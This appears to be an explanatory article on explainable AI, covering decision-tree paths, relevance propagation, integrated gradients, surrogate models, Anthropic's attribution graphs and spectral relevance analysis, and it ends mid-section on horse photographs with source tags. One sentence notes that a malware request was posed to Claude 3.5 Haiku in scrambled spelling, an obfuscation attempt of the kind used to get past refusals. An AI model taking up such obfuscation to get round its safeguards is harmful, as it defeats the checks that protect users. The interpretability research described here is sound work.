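# Tracing a model's outputs back through its workings to its training data

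## What is a path from input to output, and where does training data come in?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops methods for showing people how an AI system arrives at its outputs. It is needed mostly because of machine learning, where a training procedure, not a person, produces the rules that turn an input into an output by fitting them to a large set of past examples. The resulting rules are often too complicated for anyone to read. Some XAI methods follow one output back through the system's internal steps to the input. Others go further back, to the training examples that shaped those steps. In both cases, a "trace" is a record, exact or estimated, of the steps or causes that led to an output. A "path" is the part of a trace that runs from the input through the internal steps to the output.

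### Models, training and the numbers inside

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as a loan application, and returns an output, such as the probability that the applicant will repay. A simple credit-scoring formula might have a dozen parameters, one for each item on the application form. A neural network, which passes numbers through successive layers of small computing units, can have millions or billions.

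Training is the search for good parameter values, and the loss defines "good". It is a number that measures how badly an output misses the known answer. Under the usual loss for yes-or-no outcomes (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what really happened), a prediction of 90% costs 0.11 if the borrower repays and 2.30 if the borrower defaults. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, write the whole business in one line. If $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ are the training examples, $\theta$ the parameters and $L(z_i, \theta)$ the loss on one example, then training looks for

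$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta),$$

the parameters with the smallest average loss. Every training example has its own term in that sum. Take one out, and different parameters may minimise what remains, which changes the outputs for people who have nothing to do with that example. This is where training data comes in.

No formula gives the minimum for a neural network, so training approaches it in small steps. At each step, the software computes a gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. (The same calculation applied to inputs shows how the output would change if the input changed slightly.) Engineers usually save copies of the parameters during training, called checkpoints.

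Training data shapes a neural network's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. The activations, which are the numbers that the internal units produce for a particular input, change from one input to the next. A path through the network therefore consists of activations.

### Two questions about one output

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a 70% chance of repaying. The applicant might want to know how the trained model used the application to produce that estimate. An auditor might want to know which past loans made the model work that way. These questions sound alike, and people can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

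Before Koh and Liang, researchers studying black-box models, meaning models whose workings are too complicated to read, mostly took the model as fixed and asked how it led to a particular prediction. They altered the input and watched the output, or fitted a simpler model that approximated the original near that input. Koh and Liang instead asked where the model had come from, and framed this as a counterfactual: what would the prediction have been if a given training example had been left out of training?

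Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) describe three kinds of attribution in a common notation in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. For an output $f(\mathbf{x})$, feature attribution gives a score $\phi_i(\mathbf{x})$ to each part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or an income figure. Training data attribution gives a score $\psi_j(\mathbf{x})$ to each training example. Component attribution gives a score $\gamma_k(\mathbf{x})$ to each internal component, such as a single unit or a whole layer. These components lie in the middle of the path from input to output. Zhang, Han and colleagues argue that the three kinds differ in what they score but hardly at all in technique. Methods of all three kinds work by changing something and observing the effect on the output, computing a gradient, or fitting a simple weighted sum that imitates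 the model.

The same technique, changing one thing and observing the effect, seems to apply to both inputs and training data, but it takes much more computation for training data. Changing one feature of the input takes one more run of the finished model, while removing one training example means, strictly speaking, training the model again.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes attribution from causal effect, two ideas that are often confused. Attribution divides a single prediction into contributions from its features, while a causal effect is what would happen if someone intervened on a feature from outside. Most attribution methods compute associations relative to chosen reference data, and these are causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. For example, if low debt contributed 15 points to a loan score, that figure describes how the model calculated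 the score, but it is not evidence that paying off a credit card makes someone a safer borrower.

### One loan application, traced both ways

A decision tree is a model small enough to trace by hand. It consists of yes-or-no tests, and each answer leads either to another test or to a leaf, an end point with a prediction. Training builds the tree from the top. At each fork, the algorithm tries the available tests on the training cases that reach it and keeps the test that best separates repaid loans from unrepaid ones.

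An applicant has an income above 30,000 and debt below a third of that income. The yes answers to these two tests form a path to a leaf that holds 10 training cases. The borrower repaid in 7 of them, so the tree predicts a 70% chance of repayment. The path is a complete answer to the applicant, because anyone can repeat the tests by hand and reach the same leaf.

The auditor finds that 4 of the 7 repaid loans came from one branch office. They form a cluster, a group of training examples that belong together by content, source or effect on the model. Without them, the leaf holds 3 repaid loans out of 6, and the prediction falls by 20 percentage points to 50%. A bank that lends at 60% and above would now refuse this applicant. The path shows none of this. The branch office need not be an input to the model, and the path would look the same if those 4 loans had come from four different cities.

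The cluster's effect is also larger than the sum of its members' effects. Removing one repaid loan leaves 6 out of 9, or 66.7%, a drop of 3.3 points. Four such drops add up to 13.3 points, but removing the whole cluster lowers the prediction by 20. Removing one of the three defaults raises the prediction to 78%. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses the usual sign convention, giving a positive score to an example that pushes the model towards the right answer and a negative score to one that pushes it away.

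There is a catch, which is that all this arithmetic keeps the tree's shape fixed. The four loans also helped to decide which tests the tree contains. Suppose that 20 training cases reached the last fork, and that the algorithm had two tests to choose from there. The debt test puts 7 repaid loans and 3 defaults on one side (the applicant's leaf) and 2 repaid loans and 8 defaults on the other. A test for two years or more in the same job puts 4 repaid loans and 2 defaults on one side, and 5 repaid loans and 9 defaults on the other. The branch office's four borrowers had all just changed jobs. A crude way to rank the tests is to count the loans that end up in the minority in their leaf, where fewer is better:

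| Test at the last fork | Minority loans, all 20 cases | Minority loans, without the branch's four |
|---|---|---|
| Debt below a third of income? | 5 | 5 |
| Two years or more in the same job? | 7 | 3 |

The debt test wins with all the data, but without the four loans the job test wins, so a refitted tree would use that instead. An applicant with a steady job would then get 67% rather than 50%, because 4 of the 6 loans in that leaf were repaid. An applicant who had recently changed jobs would get 10%, from a leaf where 1 loan out of 10 was repaid.

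The numbers are invented but not unusual. The path records the winning test but not how close the runner-up came, so the 50% is an estimate that holds only if the tree would have kept its shape without the data in question. We can check this by retraining the model without that data and comparing the result with what the trace predicted. This is quick for 20 loans, but Koh and Liang call retraining for each removed example prohibitively slow for large models. They therefore use influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining.

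### What a review of the field found in 2020

Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, offer a good snapshot of how much XAI researchers were thinking about this a few years ago. They searched Google Scholar for "explainable artificial intelligence", "explainable machine learning" and "interpretable machine learning", and got several thousand results. They judged that only the first ten pages could contain relevant articles, and these gave them almost 200 peer-reviewed publications. They then followed references from one article to the next until they found nothing new, which brought the total to about 350 articles. They left out work that was not peer-reviewed, work on explanation outside computer science, and methods that help people understand a model but were not designed for explanation.

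They sorted the articles into four categories: reviews, studies of what explainability means, new methods, and evaluations of methods. New methods were the largest category, with more than 200 articles. The oldest work dates back to the 1970s and Mycin, a medical program built from IF-THEN rules. Mycin could answer a doctor's questions by going back over the rules it had used.

Vilone and Longo discuss tracing in the sense of following a path. They describe a distinction from the 1980s between trace-based explanations, which accurately reflect a system's internal reasoning and suit its designers, and reconstructive explanations, which build a readable story for the user. If a program identifies a bird by its colour, the reconstructive explanation mentions the colour, while the trace may also include the program's analysis of the photograph's background, which didn't affect the result. They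 report that the aim for neural networks was more modest, because experts could not follow these models' inferential process or prove that they would work on new cases. Researchers instead looked for ways to "trace the predictions of a model to the most influential features of the input". Their example is the heat-map, which uses colour to mark the most influential pixels in an image.

The review gives much less space to training data and treats it mainly as a source of illustrations. Some of the methods it covers pick a few typical training examples to help people understand the model. One shows the user the past cases that most resemble the new one. Another justifies a network's prediction with the three training samples whose internal activations are most similar to those of the new input. These examples are useful to look at, but their similarity doesn't show that they had any effect,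 since a past loan can look just like the new one and have made no difference to the model.

The review does include Koh and Liang's paper, but oddly lists influence functions among the methods that measure the contribution of each input feature, and describes them as applying a constant shift to the input. That description may come from a section of the paper on shifting the values of a training example. The review omits the paper's main subject, which is the effect of having a training example or not. It may have neglected work on the value of training data partly because of its search terms, since much of that work developed under other names, such as "data valuation".

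Vilone and Longo do not claim that traces reveal what a cluster of data did to a model, and they make no claim about how much storage or computing tracing requires. They do say that a model's accuracy and its explainability were "currently inversely correlated", and they pass on a warning that displaying more information might tempt a researcher to tune a model to particular cases in ways that worsen its overall performance.

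### Explanations added afterwards and explanations built in

The most durable distinction in the review is between post-hoc and ante-hoc methods. A post-hoc method explains a finished model without changing it, while an ante-hoc method makes the model explainable during training. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, further divide ante-hoc models into two kinds. Decision trees and linear formulas are interpretable by nature, while other models become interpretable only because their designers intervened, for instance by making a network compute human-readable concepts on the way to its output. They caution that a post-hoc explanation may not reflect the true grounds of the prediction, and that a built-in constraint may reduce accuracy.

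The loan tree's path is exact, with nothing added afterwards. But a saved tree typically keeps only the counts in each leaf, such as 7 out of 10, and not the list of loans behind them. Without that list, nobody can connect the leaf to a branch office. A model's path can therefore be fully visible without showing which training examples lie behind it. The phrase "inherently interpretable" tends to obscure this distinction.

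Even post-hoc methods that address only the path from input to output generally assume that a finished model can be explained without regard to how it was trained. *How to Probe* (2025) reports evidence against this for image models. The training of the classification layer, the last part of the network, greatly affected the quality of the explanations. It mattered much more than how the rest of the network was pre-trained, although the layer holds less than 10% of the parameters. The finding held across several attribution methods and types of network. So a heat-map partly reflects how the classification layer was trained, which its reader may not know.

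*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that post-hoc attribution of a language model's outputs to the input, to internal concepts or to training data can succeed in principle, but that standard practice doesn't guarantee it. The reason it gives is that ordinary training optimises for prediction and does nothing to tie the prediction to quantities that a person could inspect. This is an argument for building models differently, and its strength depends on how well post-hoc traces do when tested.

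### The field since 2020, and three claims to test

XAI has broadened considerably since Vilone and Longo mapped it. Mumuni and Mumuni devote sections of their survey to explaining language models and to using language models to explain other systems. The study of internal components has become its own research area, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside a network. Training data has also become more central. *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging* (2026), a paper on another subject, describes post-hoc explainability in passing as the search for the features or samples that influence a model, and lists influence functions under samples. Some work now combines the two questions. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* looks for the regions of particular training images that contributed to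 a prediction, and tests the result by masking those regions and retraining.

Both kinds of trace are in common use, and people make large claims for and against them. One claim is that traces show what a cluster of training data did to a model. In the loan example, the path alone did not show this, and retraining contradicted the figure from the count in the leaf, but better methods exist and researchers have tested some of them. A second claim is that such traces cannot identify certain things, which leaves open what those things are and whether the obstacle is one of principle or only of today's tools.

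The third claim is that traces reduce performance because they require storage and computing. Whether this is true depends on what "performance" means. A post-hoc method doesn't change the model, so it can take up time and disk space without making any prediction worse, but a model built to be traceable might predict less well. How much time and storage does tracing take, how much does it worsen predictions, and does anyone have to accept both?

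## How is a path traced through a neural network?

An applicant's path through a decision tree is a short list of tests that doesn't involve the rest of the tree. In a neural network, every input passes through all the units of a layer at once, and each unit sends its number to most or all of the units in the next layer. Ten fully connected layers of 100 units contain 100<sup>10</sup> routes, which is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. Tracing a path through a network therefore mostly means dividing credit for the output among the routes or the inputs. Researchers have several methods for this, which don't always give the same results.

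A network with two inputs is enough to see why:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = 2h_1 - h_2.$$

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The multipliers, such as the 2 in front of $h_1$, are parameters called weights. For the input (3, 1), $h_1$ is 4, $h_2$ is 2 and the output $y$ is 6. How much of that 6 came from $x_1$, and how much from $x_2$?

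### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. The network first runs as usual, and the software records every activation. The software then splits the output among the units of the last hidden layer, splits each unit's share among the units below it, and carries on until it reaches the inputs. These shares are the "relevance". The basic rule, which *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) lists as LRP-0, is

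$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$ (its activation times the weight between them) and $R_j$ is the relevance that has already reached unit $j$. In other words, each unit hands its relevance down in proportion to what it received on the way up.

In the example, $h_1$ contributed 8 to the output of 6 and $h_2$ contributed −2. Of the 4 that went into $h_1$, $x_1$ supplied 3 and $x_2$ supplied 1, so the 8 splits into 6 from $x_1$ and 2 from $x_2$. Of the 2 that went into $h_2$, $x_1$ supplied 3 and $x_2$ supplied −1, so the −2 splits into −3 from $x_1$ and 1 from $x_2$.

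| | Through $h_1$ | Through $h_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | −2 | 6 |

The +1 may look odd, but $h_2$ lowers the output and $x_2$ lowers $h_2$, so $x_2$ raises the output along that route.

The fractions at each unit add up to 1, so the relevance in every layer adds up to 6. This is called the conservation property. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compares it to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits and shows that it holds when there are no bias terms, constants that a unit adds to its input. If $h_1$ had a bias of 1, the output would be 8, the inputs would still get 3 each, and the remaining 2 would go to the bias.

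This arithmetic is exact, but we could have chosen a different rule. One variant adds a small number to the denominator to keep the shares from becoming very large when contributions nearly cancel, but this loses a little relevance. Another, the α<sub>1</sub>β<sub>0</sub> rule in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), shares relevance among the positive contributions only, so $h_2$ gets nothing and the inputs get 4.5 and 1.5. These also add up to 6, so we can't use conservation to choose between the rules.

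Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, also object that LRP can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. This happens with the positive-only rule if we add two units that both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and connect them to the output with weights of 1 and −1. The units cancel for every input, so the output stays the same, but the scores change from 4.5 and 1.5 to about 4.9 and 1.1. The basic rule still gives 3 and 3. Whether this is a defect depends on what the scores are for. It is bad for an applicant who only wants to know how the inputs affect the output, but someone studying the internal steps may want scores that depend on them.

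A crude way to check the scores is to set an input to 0 and measure how much the output drops. Setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers the output from 6 to 3, a drop of 3, which matches its basic score. Setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output from 6 to 2, a drop of 4, which is more than its basic score of 3.

### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted scores that depend only on the function a network computes. Gradients have this property, but a gradient at a single point can miss an input that matters. Their example is $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although $x$ is the only input and accounts for the whole output.

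Their remedy is to collect gradients along a whole line. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of whatever needs explaining, such as a black image. The software then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient on the way, and multiplies it by the distance each input has covered:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

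For the flat function with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 1/2, and multiplying it by the input's distance from the baseline, 2, gives 1, so $x$ gets full credit. In general the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness.

In the two-input network, both inputs grow in proportion from the baseline (0, 0), $x_1$ stays larger than $x_2$, and both hidden units stay on. Raising $x_1$ by 1 adds 2 to the output through $h_1$ and subtracts 1 through $h_2$, so its gradient is 1. The gradient for $x_2$ is 3. Multiplying these gradients by the inputs' distances from the baseline, 3 and 1, gives each input a score of 3, the same as basic relevance propagation.

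With the baseline (0, 1), only $x_1$ changes along the path. $x_2$ covers no distance, so it scores 0 no matter how much the network depends on it. The gradient for $x_1$ is 2 until $x_1$ reaches 1, because $h_2$ is off, and 1 for the remaining two units, so $x_1$ scores $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 4$. The scores add up to 4 rather than 6 because the output at this baseline is already 2.

Both answers are valid. The first accounts for the output's rise from 0 to 6 as both inputs appeared. The second accounts for what $x_1$ added when $x_2$ was already 1, so it equals the drop of 4 from removing $x_1$. A bank faces the same choice when it decides whether to compare an applicant with a blank form or with someone who has the same debts but no income.

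Even with a fixed baseline, the attributions can depend on the route taken to the input, which need not be a straight line. For example, starting from (0, 0), raising $x_2$ to 1 first increases the output to 2. Raising $x_1$ to 3 then increases it from 2 to 6. Along this route, the attributions are 4 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$.

| Method | Choice made by the user | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
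| Relevance propagation | Basic rule | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Relevance propagation | Positive contributions only | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | Baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | Baseline (0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Gradients along a bent route | Baseline (0, 0), $x_2$ first | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the simplest route and, they claim, the only one that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, but prove that four other sets of axioms do single out the method within a class of methods. The user supplies the baseline for all these methods, however, so no such theorem can settle the choice between "3 and 3" and "4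 and 0". *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) called how to select a baseline an open research question, and mentioned the black image as a rule of thumb for pictures. But a black pixel does not differ from a black baseline, so it scores zero even if the network recognised a black shape.

I would therefore be careful with the phrase "the path".

Anyone who feeds (3, 1) into this network gets 4, 2 and 6, but the division of credit isn't determined until someone chooses a rule, a baseline and a route.

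Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at a limited number of points. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* reports that 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of the integral. With ten evenly spaced points from the baseline (0, 1), $x_1$ gets 3.9 instead of 4, and checking completeness reveals the shortfall. This check tests the arithmetic, not whether the scores describe the network faithfully.

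Faithfulness is harder to test. Some researchers alter the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far the output falls. Others use images for which they know which region should matter, or randomise the network's parameters and check whether the heat-map changes. Sundararajan and colleagues found problems with the tests they considered. An altered image may look like nothing in the training data, and the output could fall for that reason alone. A network may also legitimately use the leaf under a butterfly, so a heat-map that marks the leaf can be right even if a person has marked only the butterfly as relevant. They turned to axioms because they could not tell a bad method from a bad model or a bad test image. Their complaint is fair, but an axiom can't show that a score is useful either.

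### Rules and trees that imitate a network

Another option is to build a simpler model, called a surrogate, that behaves like the network, without examining the network's internals. The researcher runs many inputs through the network, records its outputs, and fits a decision tree or a set of IF-THEN rules to those outputs rather than to the true answers. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of new inputs on which the two models agree. Vilone and Longo cite several reviews of such rule extraction from neural networks and other models, and describe the aim as rules that people can read and that keep some of the original model's accuracy.

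Suppose the two-input network approves a case when $y$ is at least 6. On the 16 inputs where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are whole numbers from 0 to 3, the one-line rule "approve if $x_2$ is at least 2" agrees with the network 14 times, a fidelity of 87.5%. One of the two failures is (3, 1), the input we have been trying to explain, so a rule can match the network on most inputs and still be wrong about a particular applicant.

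A tree with five tests can do better. It first checks whether $x_2$ is at least 2. If it is, the tree approves when $x_1$ is at least 1 or $x_2$ is at least 3. If not, the tree approves only when $x_1$ is at least 3 and $x_2$ is at least 1. This tree matches the network on all 16 inputs, but it never adds or subtracts the two inputs, which is all the network's hidden units do. This difference can change the decision for inputs that are not on the grid. For (2.5, 1.9), the network outputs 8.2, which is an approval, but the tree refuses.

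A path traced through a surrogate describes the surrogate exactly but the network only approximately. Fidelity measures agreement on outputs, and two models can agree on every output in a test while taking different steps to reach them. To get closer to the network's real steps, a surrogate has to imitate its layers as well as its outputs, as the most ambitious of these methods does.

### Attribution graphs

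Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published this method in March 2025. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens and calculates a score for every possible next token. Most current models are transformers, which combine attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP layers process the information at each position with units much like $h_1$ and $h_2$. A single unit typically responds to many unrelated things, so a path through these raw units would be nearly impossible to interpret.

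*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by rewriting the model in terms of more readable parts, which it calls "features". "Learned features" is a clearer name, since they are internal units and not parts of the input.

1. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers. It has millions of learned features, and a penalty during training keeps all but a few hundred or fewer inactive at any token. Many of them respond to something that a person can name, such as Texas.
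2. They put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers. The result is a "replacement model", a surrogate for the original.
3. For one particular prompt, they add back the difference between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's version, as fixed "error nodes". They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from the others, and some rescaling factors. The output now matches the original exactly.
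4. They calculate the strength of each link. The link from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the direct connections between them.
5. They prune the weak links and nodes, and group learned features with similar roles by hand.

In the two-input network, the graph would have links of 3 and 1 into $h_1$, 3 and −1 into $h_2$, and 8 and −2 into the output. The links into each unit add up to the input to its ReLU. The graph needs no transcoder or error nodes because the units are already readable. It also includes the intermediate steps of the calculation, which a pair of scores like "3 and 3" omits.

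*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The researchers asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it produced "Austin". In the graph, learned features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features in the original model weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model produced "Sacramento". These interventions are good evidence that the intermediate step through Texas is real, and much better evidence than a heat-map over the words of the prompt could provide.

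### How faithful the graphs are

The graph is exact for the replacement model on one prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the replacement model matches the original only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it. Anything else the graph implies about the original model is a hypothesis. Ameisen and colleagues tested such hypotheses in several ways on an 18-layer research model.

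Without error nodes or frozen attention, the largest replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of a set of prompts. The set included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivial cases. This is low fidelity for a surrogate, but impressive for a model whose MLP layers have all been replaced.

They also switched off each learned feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much other features changed in the original model. The graphs' predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, where 1 means the two rank the effects in the same order and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. This figure somewhat overstates the graphs' accuracy. The researchers explain that with attention frozen, the experiment is almost bound to confirm the direct links, so the informative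 results are those for effects that pass through other features.

Those longer effects are less reliable. When the researchers disturbed both models in the same way, the changes one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). But the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the discrepancies compounded over further layers. A link between neighbouring steps in a graph therefore deserves more trust than an explanation that runs through the whole model.

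The graphs are incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and they say that even there the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million learned features and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Pruning the graphs removes more detail. Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour.

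A graph can fail much worse on a given prompt than averages suggest. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so they could not trace the path further. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, but explaining why the model made something up would require knowing why a feature was off. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, for example, and features for familiar names suppress them.

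Frozen attention causes another gap. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph correctly traced this to the earlier "Sally", but it left out the interesting part, which is why the model drew on that word and not another.

### Repairs and extensions since 2025

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explained much of the missing attention computation in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention score depends on a pair of positions, so they split it into contributions from pairs of learned features, one at each position. In the Aunt Sally example, part of the score came from a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When they removed that feature's effect on the relevant attention, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. However, their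 method made links through the MLP layers nonlinear, which ties the graph even more closely to a single prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, uses a single run of the original model, rather than a replacement model, to trace what causes attention.

Better transcoders should shrink the error nodes. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight language model, and allocated its limited number of active features to whichever layers needed them most. It left 27.07% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, against 32.17% for their version of the type Anthropic had used, and it needed fewer active features. In the middle layers (15 to 19), more than 40% of the variance went unexplained when every layer had the same limit on active features,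 and the new method reduced that by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

Low reconstruction error alone does not show that a transcoder is a good substitute for a layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) separates reconstruction (how well a transcoder reproduces a layer's output) from replacement (how well the rebuilt model behaves as a whole). According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody carries a bound on the approximation error through to the links in the graph, so a reader can see that there is an error but not how wrong it might make a particular link.

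Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found a specific source of such errors in graphs built with sparse autoencoders, which are related to transcoders but reproduce a layer's activations instead of an MLP's output. The ones he tested keep only the highest-scoring features at each position, for example 16 out of 32,768. Switching off one feature changed this selection in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, but the usual graph assumes that it stays the same. On one pair of layers in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the median error of the predicted change was 0.739, where predicting no change would give an error of 1. Redoing the selection after the intervention reduced the median error to 0.121.

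The two-input network shows the same weakness, because a graph drawn at one input describes only the units that are on at that input. At (3, 1) the gradient of the output with respect to $x_2$ is 3, so raising $x_2$ from 1 to 5 would raise the output from 6 to 18 if the gradient stayed the same. The output actually rises to 16, because $h_2$ switches off along the way.

However, in a test of whether verbs agreed with their subjects, Li's corrected graph predicted the change in the model's output less accurately than the ordinary one did. A graph can evidently represent the learned features more accurately without predicting the model's behaviour better. His 0.739 also comes from a tiny model and a strict cut-off, so it may not hold for the graphs of Haiku.

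The method has spread. In May 2025 Anthropic released code for using it on open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds similar graphs for models that take both images and text. *DifFRACT* (2026) does so for an image generator, and checks the graphs by switching off features in the original generator, because a graph can be internally consistent and still wrong about the model.

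### Where the training data is missing

None of these calculations refers to a training example. Relevance propagation uses activations and weights, integrated gradients use a baseline and the network's function, and a surrogate uses the network's outputs. As with the loan tree, the path doesn't show which training data influenced it.

An attribution graph doesn't identify the training data a model learned from. Researchers label the learned features in a graph by looking at texts that activate them, but a text that activates the Texas feature need not have helped create it. Lindsey and colleagues took the texts they display from public datasets. Their graph shows that the model got from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, but the model could have learned this from an atlas, from news reports or from many passing mentions. To find out, researchers have to either group many paths and compare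 the groups with the training data, or calculate the influence of the training examples.

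## What do grouped paths reveal about the training data?

A pattern across thousands of paths can point to some of the training data, though a single path contains no reference to it. Suppose a bank runs 10,000 past applications through a neural network and computes a relevance score for every field on every form. In 300 of the approvals, nearly all the relevance falls on the branch office and hardly any on income. If an analyst sorts the applications by how similar their scores are, these 300 will form their own group. She then looks up that branch in the training data and finds that almost all of its past borrowers repaid. She would naturally conclude that the network learned from those loans to favor applications from that branch.

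That conclusion combines two claims. The first is that the network uses the branch, which the analyst can check by changing the branch on an application and seeing whether the output changes. The second is that those particular loans are the reason it does. Editing applications can't establish the second claim, because the network has already been trained. She would have to change the training data, by leaving out the branch's loans or shuffling the branch codes, then retrain the network and see whether the group disappears. The best-known studies of grouped paths test the trained network but don't retrain it.

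### Spectral relevance analysis

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced a way to sort the heat-maps of a whole dataset, called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It has five steps:

1. Compute a heat-map for every image of a class, such as "horse", with layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink the heat-maps to the same small size by adding up the relevance in each square of a grid. The main experiments used 20 by 20 squares, and sizes from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave much the same results.
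3. Link each heat-map to the few others that resemble it most. In the matrix $W$, the entry $w_{ij}$ is 1 if heat-maps $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 if they don't.
4. Calculate the eigenvalues of $L = D - W$, where $D$ holds the number of links that each heat-map has. Eigenvalues are characteristic numbers of a matrix, and the smallest ones show how many groups there are. (In practice the researchers used a rescaled version of $L$.)
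5. Look at the groups, usually on a flat map that a program called t-SNE draws so that similar heat-maps lie close together.

Six heat-maps can illustrate the fourth step. If they form two groups of three, with each heat-map linked to the other two in its group and to none outside it, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The number of zeros equals the number of separate groups. Real heat-maps rarely separate so cleanly. With one link between the two groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one zero remains, but the jump from 0.44 to 3, known as the eigengap, still indicates two groups. The eigenvector for 0.44 assigns each heat-map a number, roughly 1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1 and −1, and the sign shows which group the heat-map is in.

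The software groups the heat-maps without anyone specifying in advance what to look for. A person then has to examine the groups and work out what the heat-maps in each have in common, so Lapuschkin and colleagues call the method semi-automated.

### The horse photographs with a source tag

The researchers tried SpRAy on two models using PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 classes of object. The first was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image model that summarises small patches of a picture as statistics and weighs these with a linear formula. The second was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and then on PASCAL images. The models recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 80.45% and 81.60% respectively.

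The two classifiers' heat-maps were very different. For the neural network, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group, and the same was true of the raw photographs. The Fisher vector classifier's heat-maps had clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues and fell into four groups. In one group, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another, on wooden hurdles and other things that surround a horse at a show. The other two groups, one of portrait-format photographs and one of landscape-format, had the relevance on a source tag, a small copyright notice near the bottom of the picture.

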